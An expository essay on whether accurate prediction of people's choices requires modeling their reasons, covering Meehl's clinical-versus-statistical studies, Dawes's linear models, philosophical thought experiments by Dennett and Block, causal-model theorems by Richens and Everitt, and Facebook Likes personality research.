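# Whether Accurate Choice Prediction Requires Modeling a Person's Reasons

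## Choices, reasons and statistical shortcuts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of forecasting what a person will do. A clinician interviews the person, reads their file, forms a view of their motives and predicts from that. A clerk predicts from a statistical table showing what happened to earlier people with the same test scores, age or criminal record. Meehl, who practised psychotherapy himself, wanted to know which method is right more often. Employers, courts, shops and websites now forecast people's choices from records that nobody reads to learn about motives. People still dispute whether such forecasts can be accurate without some account of why people act as they do, and whether their accuracy gives anyone grounds for saying what would be good for the people they cover.

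Meehl's evidence was a collection of existing comparisons, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces several of Meehl's accounts. Theodore Sarbin followed 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939 and compared two forecasts of their first-quarter grades. For one, a clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation that came from an earlier sample. For the other, the university's counsellors had the same two numbers, along with interest and personality inventories, further aptitude tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, another interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the counsellors' forecasts correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, while the clerk's correlated .45 and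 .70. The difference was not statistically significant, so the counsellors' extra information gave them no measurable advantage.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess applied a cruder method to 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, including the crime, the length of the sentence, the father's nationality and the county of indictment, and counted how many favoured a successful parole and how many did not. When the count predicted success, it was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful.

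Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, that compared statistical forecasts with clinicians' forecasts. In all but one, the statistical forecast did about as well as the clinician's or better. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the forecasts were of success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and that some researchers had tested their equations on the same cases they had used to set the weights.

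A *reason*, or motive, is a consideration that a person sees as favouring an action and acts on. Monday's exam, for example, is a student's reason for staying in tonight. A *correlate* is a feature that varies with a choice in the data, whether or not it plays any part in why the person chooses. The county of indictment may be a correlate of breaking parole, but it is hardly ever a person's reason for breaking it. The same fact can be both a correlate and a reason, as when poor marks correlate with dropping out and are also a student's reason for leaving. A *shortcut predictor* succeeds through correlates and does not represent the person's reasons, even if its inputs include facts that are reasons. Burgess's count and a model that infers personality from Facebook Likes are both shortcut predictors.

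A predictor's *target* is the quantity it is trained and scored on, such as grades in Sarbin's study or parole outcomes in Burgess's. Neither is purely a choice. Grades depend on talent, teaching and luck as well as the student's decisions, so an equation that predicts grades is weaker evidence that choices can be predicted without modeling reasons than one that predicts which course a student will pick. Much of the work that followed Meehl has the same limitation.

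### How accuracy is scored

The simplest score is the *hit rate*, the share of predictions that come true, but it means very little on its own. If 90 of every 100 parolees stay out of trouble, a rule that predicts success for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time without using any information about individual parolees. The *baseline* is the accuracy achievable without such information, for example by always predicting the most common outcome. A predictor should be judged only by how far its hit rate exceeds the baseline.

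In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) recounts how a physician challenged him to predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes proposed a formula, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. Suitable records already existed for 42 couples, in each of which one partner had kept a log. Of the 30 couples who were happily married by that partner's account, only two argued more often than they had intercourse, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The formula therefore sorts 40 of the 42 couples correctly (95 per cent), compared with 30 (71 per cent) for answering "happy" every time.

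For outcomes that come in degrees, researchers mostly report the *correlation* coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, which is 16 per cent for a correlation of .4 and 4 per cent for .2. Predicting the average for everyone accounts for none of the variation, so the baseline here is zero. The correlation does not reflect constant error, so it would stay the same if every prediction were too high by the same amount. In another of the studies that Meehl reviewed, by Melton, counsellors overestimated the grades of freshmen, and Melton could see how much this reduced their accuracy because he measured the average size of their errors.

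Any of these scores overstates a predictor's accuracy when the researcher computes it on the cases used to build the predictor. An equation with adjustable weights fits chance patterns in its sample as well as real regularities, and the remedy is to score it on *held-out data*, cases that played no part in building it. Dawes predicted professors' ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon. The weights that best fitted the whole sample gave a correlation of .54, but weights fitted to half the students and tested on the other half gave only .38. Testing on held-out data can show that a predictor has fitted noise. But held-out cases usually come from the same place and period as the rest, so they do not show how the predictor would perform under a *change of circumstances*, a difference between the conditions of its training and those of its use. Statisticians call this distribution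 shift.

### Formulas after Meehl

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour on a common scale and averaged them. Statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes, put the share of studies that favoured the clinician at no more than 5 per cent, so around half the comparisons or somewhat more were near-ties. Experts seldom did better than formulas, but they did about as well so often that the popular claim that formulas beat experts is too strong. Experts also cost more, which Meehl thought decisive. He wrote in 1986 that charging a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a worse forecast was bad ethics, even if it felt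 warmer to the forecaster.

Dawes asked how good the formula has to be. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" linear model, the analyst chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes tested "improper" models, whose weights are chosen in other ways. For the Oregon students, he used scores on a standard admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college to predict the ratings that professors gave 111 students some years after admission. On held-out data, the model's predictions correlated .38 with the professors' ratings when it used fitted weights and .48 when it used equal weights. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the professors' ratings.

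That last figure is less damning than it looks. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for it, and with so few a correlation of .19 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56. The committee had also turned away the applicants it liked least, which narrows the range over which its judgement could prove itself. But other tasks, with more people in them, gave a similar picture. With his colleague Bernard Corrigan, Dawes even drew weights at random, ten thousand sets for each task, and fixed only their signs, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. These are the correlations that Dawes reports:

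| Task | Average human judge | Average random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients, 29 clinicians | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students, 80 judges in Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, 41 judges in Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings, Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

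Five of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, but even the best did no better than the fitted formula.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Put M predictors on a common scale, let the i-th correlate with the outcome at rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average correlation among the predictors themselves. Their plain sum then correlates with the outcome at

Σrᵢ / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄).

Three predictors that each correlate .3 with the outcome, but not with one another, have a combined correlation of .52 with it. If they correlate .5 with one another, the combined correlation is still .37. Adding the predictors together lets their separate errors partly cancel, and the exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. People, by contrast, weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

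Dawes was also clear that people still have to decide which facts to record and in which direction each one counts. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of the biopsies and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did. The marriage formula does not include an explanation of why lovemaking and quarrels bear on happiness, but Dawes had at least a rough idea when he picked them. So a simple model can predict well and still rely on a good deal of human understanding in its design. That reliance is probably not necessary in principle, since with enough records an algorithm can pick its own variables.

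Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's finding applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where individual predictions count only on average. Under those conditions, statistical decision theory favours the statistical rule. Critics have long objected to this averaging. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a rate found among many men is not a fact about any one of them.

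### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example on the clinician's side. Suppose a table uses a professor's age, field and score on an introversion test to give a probability of nine in ten that he will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learned that he had broken his leg, nobody would keep that estimate.

In the table, nine in ten professors with the same age, field and introversion went. The table has no column for broken legs, so the figure is the same whether or not this professor has one. Adding a column would hardly help, because broken legs are rare and the sample may not include any professor who had one on a film night. The table estimates P(goes | age, field, introversion), but predicting tonight's choice requires P(goes | age, field, introversion, broken leg), which can't be estimated by counting cases if the sample has none.

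An observer who knows what the outing involves does not need the cases. Going to the cinema means getting down the stairs, crossing town and sitting upright for two hours, and a man with a fresh fracture can manage little of this, and only with pain. The observer can predict better still if he also knows why the professor goes. A man who goes for the film will wait a week, but one who has promised to introduce it to a full house may turn up on crutches. The fracture and the table entries are the same for both men, but the sensible predictions differ because their reasons do. The observer can use the same knowledge to predict the effect of a snowstorm, a power cut or a death in the family, even if nobody listed these events beforehand. A bigger table would fill some of the gaps, and with hospital records for a million people a fracture becomes one more correlate. Other gaps would remain, because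 unusual circumstances combine in more ways than any archive covers.

Meehl did not think this entitled clinicians to overrule tables whenever a patient seemed special. He warned that they see broken legs much too often. A broken leg is an unusual exception because anyone can verify it and it nearly settles the matter by itself. Clinicians usually have only an impression from an interview, which may be wrong or may not bear on the outcome. Suppose a table is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a clinician reverses it in 20 that seem exceptional. If those 20 are really like the others, the table would have been right in 15 of them and the clinician is right in 5, so the total falls from 75 to 65. The clinician improves on the table only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases he reverses.

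In Melton's study, fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, made forecasts about freshmen immediately after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly better. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only of borderline significance. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had outperformed the clinicians who attempted the same task. He advised sceptical clinicians to keep a written record of their own predictions, including the misses.

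Meehl could hold both views because real broken legs are rare. If one turns up on one evening in a thousand, an observer who catches every one raises the hit rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a study of a few hundred people to detect. A predictor with a model of people's reasons and one without can therefore be equally accurate on average and differ only when circumstances change. Meehl still saw some worth in understanding patients. In *Wanted: A Good Cookbook*, an essay from soon after the book, he joked that to predict a patient one should avoid talking to him or thinking about him. But he also credited the clinician with certain unique abilities, a conclusion he had reached partly by watching his own mind at work as a therapist, though he did not expect those abilities to show up in straight prediction.

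### Accuracy and a person's good

Whether accurate prediction requires a model of a person's reasons is a question about how a predictor works, so it has to be answered separately for each system. Meehl's and Dawes's studies support the limited conclusion that a predictor can do without such a model when it uses a few well-chosen facts, chooses among a small set of outcomes and is scored on average. Robert Holt, one of Meehl's critics, suggested in 1970 that prediction, unlike understanding, may not be a very important part of clinical judgement. Dawes granted that the two are different, but thought that understanding a person must bring some ability to predict him. That seems right, so persistently bad predictions are grounds for doubting that somebody understands a patient. Good predictions do not prove understanding, however, because a statistical table can produce them.

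Whether accurate prediction supports a claim about what is good for someone depends first on what is being predicted. A *person's good*, or well-being, is what makes the person's life go well for them, and hardly any of these studies tried to measure it. Burgess predicted the outcome of parole, which interests prison authorities whether or not the parolee is flourishing. Dawes remarked that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody had precisely defined and nobody could assess until twenty years after the doctorate. A committee can still add up three indicators that probably go with it, but cannot report a hit rate for the sum because it has no outcome to check the sum against. If predictions are instead scored against a measurable substitute, as when websites count clicks and treat them as preferences, the resulting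 accuracy applies only to the substitute.

The marriage ratings come closest to measuring a person's good, because people rated their own marriages. In a Texas replication with 28 couples, the formula correlated .81 with their happiness, compared with .40 in an earlier Oregon study. Dawes suspected that the correlation was higher because the Texans gave their ratings after the weeks of record-keeping rather than before. One of them decided to get a divorce when she realised that she was fighting more than loving. This correlate of her unhappiness became a reason for leaving once she noticed it, but the formula could not predict whether she would be better off if she left.

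That depends partly on what a person's good consists in, which philosophers disagree about. Hedonists think it consists in pleasant experience and freedom from unpleasant experience. On desire-based accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want or, in many versions, what they would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. On objective-list accounts, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

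Once the professor's leg has healed, the table again gives a nine in ten chance that he will go to the cinema. To conclude that the evening would be good for him, a hedonist must add that he will enjoy it, and an objective list theorist must add that it contains something worth having. The table includes neither claim. The prediction comes closest to supporting the conclusion on the simplest desire-based account, since a man who goes to the cinema presumably wants to go. But he may want to go tonight and, if he thought about it, want much more to finish his book.

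## Whether a perfect predictor could do without reasons

Meehl's tables made mistakes, so someone who understood the professor's reasons might have predicted better than the tables on the night he broke his leg. The predictions of a predictor that never made mistakes could not be improved on. Nobody has built one, but philosophers have imagined several, partly to ask whether such a predictor could still miss something about people.

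### Martians who predict from physics

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes how people ordinarily predict one another. They treat a person as a rational agent, work out what he ought to want and what he ought to believe given what he has seen and heard, and expect him to act on those beliefs to get what he wants. Dennett calls this the *intentional strategy*. It can narrow the many legal moves in a chess position to perhaps half a dozen likely ones, but it can't predict the exact orders a stock trader places. Dennett also thinks that having beliefs is simply being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety.

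The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street only as particles, from which they compute the closing Dow Jones average days ahead. They don't need to think of anyone as having beliefs. It seems to follow that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who cannot do this calculation.

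Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. He could have dialled with the other hand or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. All these possible movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and Martians who do not see this miss a real pattern.

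Dennett also imagines a Martian competing with a human to make predictions. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then telling him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the whole journey, including a moment five miles away when the car slows down and so avoids a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who cannot see how anyone could know without those calculations that the driver would get back into the car after buying the wine.

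Because of his ignorance, the Martian has to work harder and cannot explain his opponent's success, but his forecasts are just as accurate. He could also discover that the outcome did not depend on the route, by repeating the calculation with a road closed and finding that the wine still arrives. The example therefore supports the claim that there is more to know about people than what they will do, but it does not show that a predictor with unlimited powers of calculation needs this further knowledge.

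Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. A Martian who makes a bet with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs, and beings who observe, theorise and communicate must think of themselves the same way. So even if the Martians fail to apply the concepts of belief and desire to humans, they must have those concepts. A computer that solved the same equations without understanding anything would avoid this problem. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes one that calculates what a person will type from the positions, velocities and charges of all the particles in the person's body.

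The particles in such a computer's calculation include whatever in the brain makes up a belief, but nothing in the calculation identifies any group of them as something the person sees as favouring an action. The computer therefore doesn't represent the person's reasons, just as a photocopier reproduces every word of a contract without representing who owes what to whom.

### A machine made of stored answers

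Block's main example, which uses no physics, is aimed at the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense, and writes those replies in the character of Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to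 the programmers.

The same machine can serve as a predictor. Block allows that the programmers might use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then give her answer to any question, including questions about what she would choose, just by matching strings. But if the theory was psychological, the programmers would have used a model of her reasons to fill in the replies. Block notes that an identical machine could in principle come about by cosmic accident. Its answers would not come from anyone's model, but nobody could tell that they were the answers Aunt Bertha would give without checking them against her or a theory of her.

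One objection is that the list would be too long. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations to list, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough for that. He added that the programmers could shrink the list by using Basic English, which has 850 words, and storing the conversations as a branching tree. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case any amount of information would fit inside a head. He admitted that clever storage methods only postpone the problem of the list growing too large.

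This is a fair defence of the counterexample, and it shows that a predictor with no model of reasons is logically possible. But it does not help anyone who has to build one. A person who faces 100 yes-or-no decisions can leave any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different records. A predictor that people could actually build must therefore treat many different cases as alike, and its accuracy depends heavily on which similarities it uses.

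There are three ways to predict someone's choices without representing their reasons. The Martians calculate from physical causes, which would include a broken leg. Block's machine retrieves stored answers, and works only in the circumstances its makers listed. A shortcut predictor uses correlates of the choice, and its forecasts stay accurate only while those correlates vary with the choice as they did in its data. The Martians and Block's machine show that a predictor could in principle do without reasons, but actual systems, from Burgess's parole count to Centaur, a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments, have neither a complete physics nor a complete list of answers.

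### How people predict one another

People themselves may nevertheless rely mostly on correlates. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that her colleagues have exaggerated how often people predict one another by working out beliefs and desires. More often, she thinks, they rely on a person's character traits, stereotypes about his group, what people usually do in the situation, or what he has done before. A diner expects the waiter to bring the bill without considering what the waiter wants. A woman expects her brother to be late because he always is. On Andrews's account, people turn to beliefs and desires mainly to explain behaviour, especially odd behaviour. If she is right, people often predict one another without modeling reasons, and it would be strange to insist that a machine must model reasons to predict people well.

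Dennett held that people use the intentional strategy so habitually that they overlook its part in shaping their expectations. That would explain why the diner does not notice herself reasoning about the waiter, but it is not evidence that she is doing so. Better evidence comes from cases where the methods give different forecasts. Suppose a woman goes to room 12 for a meeting every Tuesday, and this week the organiser has moved it to room 30. Her past behaviour suggests she will go to room 12. People usually go where their meeting is, which suggests room 30. She will go to room 30 if she has read the organiser's message and to room 12 if she has not, so only someone who keeps track of what she believes will get both cases right.

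Andrews could answer that "people who miss the message go to the old room" is just one more generalisation about situations, but it would also have to cover a phone call, a note on the door and a remark overheard in the lift, which are alike in that each would lead the woman to believe that the meeting has moved. Some traits also involve reasons, even if they do not appear to. To call a man generous is partly to say that he treats other people's needs as a reason to give, though to call him clumsy implies nothing about his reasons. Andrews's point still holds for routine conduct, which is much of what people do. Forecasting it accurately is no evidence that the forecaster, human or machine, has modelled anyone's reasons.

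### What robust prediction requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes in circumstances must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A *causal model* is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it gives the result of an *intervention*, a change that somebody makes from outside. Researchers write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when X happens to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x.

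Suppose a friend invites the professor to the cinema on half of all evenings. The professor goes on 80 per cent of the evenings when he is invited and on 30 per cent of the others. The invitations may cause him to go, or they may make no difference, because the friend tends to ask on evenings when the professor has no marking to do and would have gone anyway. A predictor whose data record only invitations and outings cannot tell which explanation is right. It does equally well in either case by forecasting that he will go when invited and stay in otherwise.

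Now the friend starts tossing a coin to decide whether to ask. If invitations affect whether the professor goes, he still goes on 80 per cent of evenings with one and 30 per cent without, and the old rule is still the best one. If they do not, he goes on 55 per cent of evenings whether or not he is invited. On evenings without an invitation, the old rule is then right 45 per cent of the time, while a forecast that he will go would be right 55 per cent. The gap of ten percentage points is the predictor's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score in those circumstances.

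Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an outsider tells the predictor that the friend now invites the professor every evening, but that the cinema is open on only a random fraction q of evenings. If the invitations affect whether the professor goes, he goes on 0.8q of evenings, and a predictor with no regret switches its forecast from "stays in" to "goes" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. If they have no effect, he goes on 0.55q of evenings, and the switch comes at about q = 0.909. The outsider can divide 0.5 by the switching point to recover P(goes | do(invited)), which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, using only the forecasts. Any predictor that switches at the right point must therefore contain that information in some form, however it was built or trained.

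The general result rests on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. This holds for a forecast that the professor never hears about, but not for one that he hears and reacts to. There must also be no single decision rule that is best in all circumstances. The agent may receive information about what has changed, since this only makes its task easier. The most demanding assumption is that regret stays low under every *local intervention* on every environmental variable, including those the agent does not observe, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes, shifts or otherwise alters a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables.

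Under these assumptions, except in some finely balanced environments, the decisions of an agent with no regret determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its score. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

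A follow-up concerns new goals rather than new circumstances. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone they recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

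√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for sequences of 51 subgoals and 0.05 for sequences of 201. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. A predictor that makes one forecast at a time and receives its score at once resembles such an agent more than a planner, so the 2025 result gives little reason to think it has a model of the world. The 2024 theorem does apply to single forecasts, but only if they stay good under an enormous range of changes. Good results on held-out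 data from the same population are far from meeting that condition.

### Whether the causes have to be reasons

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason makes an action intelligible without being its cause. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a professor wants to see a film and also wants to get away from his marking. Both are reasons to go out, but he may go only because of the marking. Davidson thought that the best account of this "because" is causal.

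Davidson's claim and the theorem together suggest a short argument. A robust predictor of choices must have a causal model of what influences them. Reasons are among the causes of choices. So a robust predictor must model reasons. If this argument were sound, every predictor that does not represent why people act would fail under some change of circumstances.

The conclusion does not follow, because Richens and Everitt start from a given list of variables, which need not include a person's reasons. The Martians' perfect causal model of the stockbroker, for example, has particles as its variables. Davidson himself held in "Mental Events" (1970) that every mental event is also a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. If the professor's desire to see the film is an event in his brain, a predictor can describe that event in neural terms and include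 it as a cause without representing it as something he sees as a reason to go out for the evening.

A predictor can also leave out the middle of a causal chain. Suppose an invitation makes the professor want to see the film, and this desire makes him go. A model that links invitations directly to outings will then correctly predict the effect of every change in the invitations, and a variable for what he wants would not improve its predictions. The predictor needs that variable only if it must also handle changes that affect his desire in some other way, such as a friend telling him that the film is dreadful.

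A behaviourist could add the friend's remark to the list of circumstances and still leave out the want. But the friend could also put the professor off the film by letter, in French, or by raising an eyebrow at the title. A predictor with unlimited storage could hold a separate entry for each, like Block's machine, but one of feasible size has to group them, and the grouping that works is by what they lead him to believe about the film. Some part of the predictor would then vary with his belief and affect the forecast much as the belief affects him, which comes close to modeling a reason. Dennett's real pattern would also have a use that it did not have for the Martians, because a limited predictor can hardly do without the economy it provides. This is a plausible conjecture about efficient predictors, but the theorem does not establish it.

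Even a variable for a belief or a desire may not represent a reason. In a later essay, Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realizes that he could loosen his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the fall, but he does not let go for a reason. A predictor could forecast the fall from the belief and the desire without representing whether it was an accident or a murder. Richens and colleagues similarly limit what they claim for their own result, which establishes that an agent's choices encode a model of the environment, but not that the agent plans with the model or, in any deeper sense, knows what is in it.

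Better evidence that a predictor models reasons would come from changes that affect one reason but not the others. Suppose two professors go to the cinema equally often, one for the films and the other to escape his marking. If a colleague takes over the marking, a predictor that models their reasons should change its forecast only for the second professor, and should do so from the first evening, before it has new data to learn from. A shortcut predictor might also pass this test if its data included enough similar cases, so the test provides the strongest evidence when the change is unfamiliar.

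A perfect record would not give a predictor knowledge of what is good for anyone. The Martians could compute every word the stockbroker will ever say about his life, including any regrets about the order, but their physics, like Meehl's table, includes no claim about what makes a life go well. If someone asked Block's machine whether Aunt Bertha was happy, it would give her own answer, which is real evidence about what is good for her but only as reliable as she is. Richens and Everitt's converse result shows that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal defined on its variables, but somebody still has to supply the goal. A friend who wanted the professor to finish his book and a cinema chain that wanted him out every night could use the same model of him.

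## Personality judged from Facebook Likes

Burgess chose the 21 facts in his parole count himself. A Facebook profile contains far more facts about its owner, and with enough profiles a computer can identify the useful ones. Between 2007 and 2012, an application called myPersonality offered Facebook users psychological tests, and many users shared their scores and profiles with researchers. The profiles included their Likes, the clicks that show approval of a band, a brand, a slogan or anything else with a page on the site. Two studies used this data to predict test scores from Likes, and the later one reported that a computer could judge people's personalities more accurately than their friends could.

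Both studies predicted scores on the *Big Five*, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a willingness to try new things. Conscientious people are organised and responsible, extraverts are outgoing and energetic, and agreeable people are kind and cooperative. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood. Each trait is a scale, and psychologists usually place people on it with a questionnaire, in which people say whether statements such as "I usually dominate the discussions I have with others" describe them (an example from *Personality Data*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter).

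### From a table of Likes to a prediction

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) started with a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained a 1 if the volunteer had clicked that Like and a 0 otherwise. About ten million cells, roughly three in a thousand, contained a 1.

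A regression with 55,814 weights would fit a great deal of noise, so the researchers first shortened the rows. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that approximates a large table M as a product of smaller ones:

M ≈ U S Vᵀ

V describes 100 patterns of Likes that tend to occur together, S gives the strength of each pattern, and U gives each volunteer a value on every pattern. One pattern might include Likes for several heavy metal bands and a brand of guitar. The technique finds these patterns from the Likes, without any information about what the pages contain. Each volunteer now had 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, instead of 55,814.

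The last step was ordinary regression. For age, the computer found the weights that best fitted volunteers of known age in the formula

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀.

It did the same for personality scores. For attributes with two values, such as gender, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability. To test each formula on data that had not been used to fit it, they divided the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been predicted.

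Predictions from people's Likes correlated .75 with age, .43 with openness, .40 with extraversion, .39 with intelligence test scores and about .3 with the other three personality traits. When people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated only .50, so their Likes predicted their score almost as well as their earlier answers did. For the other personality traits, Likes did about half as well as earlier answers.

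Kosinski and colleagues also reported that the model correctly classified gay and straight men in 88 per cent of cases, and Democrats and Republicans in 85 per cent. Each figure is the probability that the model ranks two people correctly when one is chosen at random from each group, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent. This is easily confused with the hit rate, the share of all people classified correctly. The researchers labelled only 4.3 per cent of the men gay, based on their profiles, so labelling every man straight would have given a hit rate of 95.7 per cent.

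Some of the useful Likes make obvious sense. Fans of "Science" and of *The Colbert Report*, a satirical news programme, tended to do well on the intelligence test. But so did fans of thunderstorms and curly fries, and Kosinski and colleagues could see no obvious connection between the fries and intelligence. If some bright students had started the curly fries page and it had spread among their friends, liking it would be a sign of having clever friends, but only until a restaurant chain advertised the page to everybody. The model gives no way to foresee this change. The held-out test would not reveal the weakness either, because all ten groups used the same website in the same years.

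### The computer against friends and family

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, had 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. This time the regression worked on the Likes directly. It used a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

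Here yᵢ is volunteer i's questionnaire score, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the volunteer liked page j and 0 otherwise. The first part of the formula penalises errors, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting how heavily. This second penalty reduces the weights of many uninformative Likes to exactly zero. The predicted score is the starting value w₀ plus the weights of the pages the person has liked.

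The volunteers could also invite friends and relatives to describe them on a ten-item version of the questionnaire. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a press release, 17,622 volunteers had one such judge and 14,410 had two. Averaged over the five traits, the computer's predictions correlated .56 with the volunteers' own scores, and the friends' ratings correlated .49 with them. The researchers also calculated how many Likes the computer needed to be more accurate than different kinds of judge:

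| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough to overtake a relative but not a spouse.

A correlation of .56 means that the predictions account for about 31 per cent of the variation in people's scores, compared with about 24 per cent for a correlation of .49. Most of the variation is therefore beyond both the computer and the friends. Another way to compare them is to pick two volunteers at random and ask which of them is more extraverted. If predictions and scores both follow a bell curve, the chance of ordering the pair correctly is

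1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 69 per cent for .56 and 66 per cent for .49. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the computer's lead over the friends is small compared with the lead that both have over chance.

The computer also had an advantage over the friends because it was trained solely to predict questionnaire answers from Likes, using tens of thousands of completed questionnaires. A friend may know a man well without knowing how he fills in forms. The friends could also express what they knew only through ten questionnaire items. The scoring treated the man's own answers as correct, so if he wrongly thought himself a good listener, a friend who knew better was marked wrong.

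Psychologists have a decent reason for scoring judges against people's own answers. Self-report questionnaires rest on the principle, as W. W. Norton puts it, that "the world's best expert about your personality is very probably you." But this kind of score cannot show that a predictor knows people better than they know themselves, because a perfect score would only mean that it had reproduced their answers.

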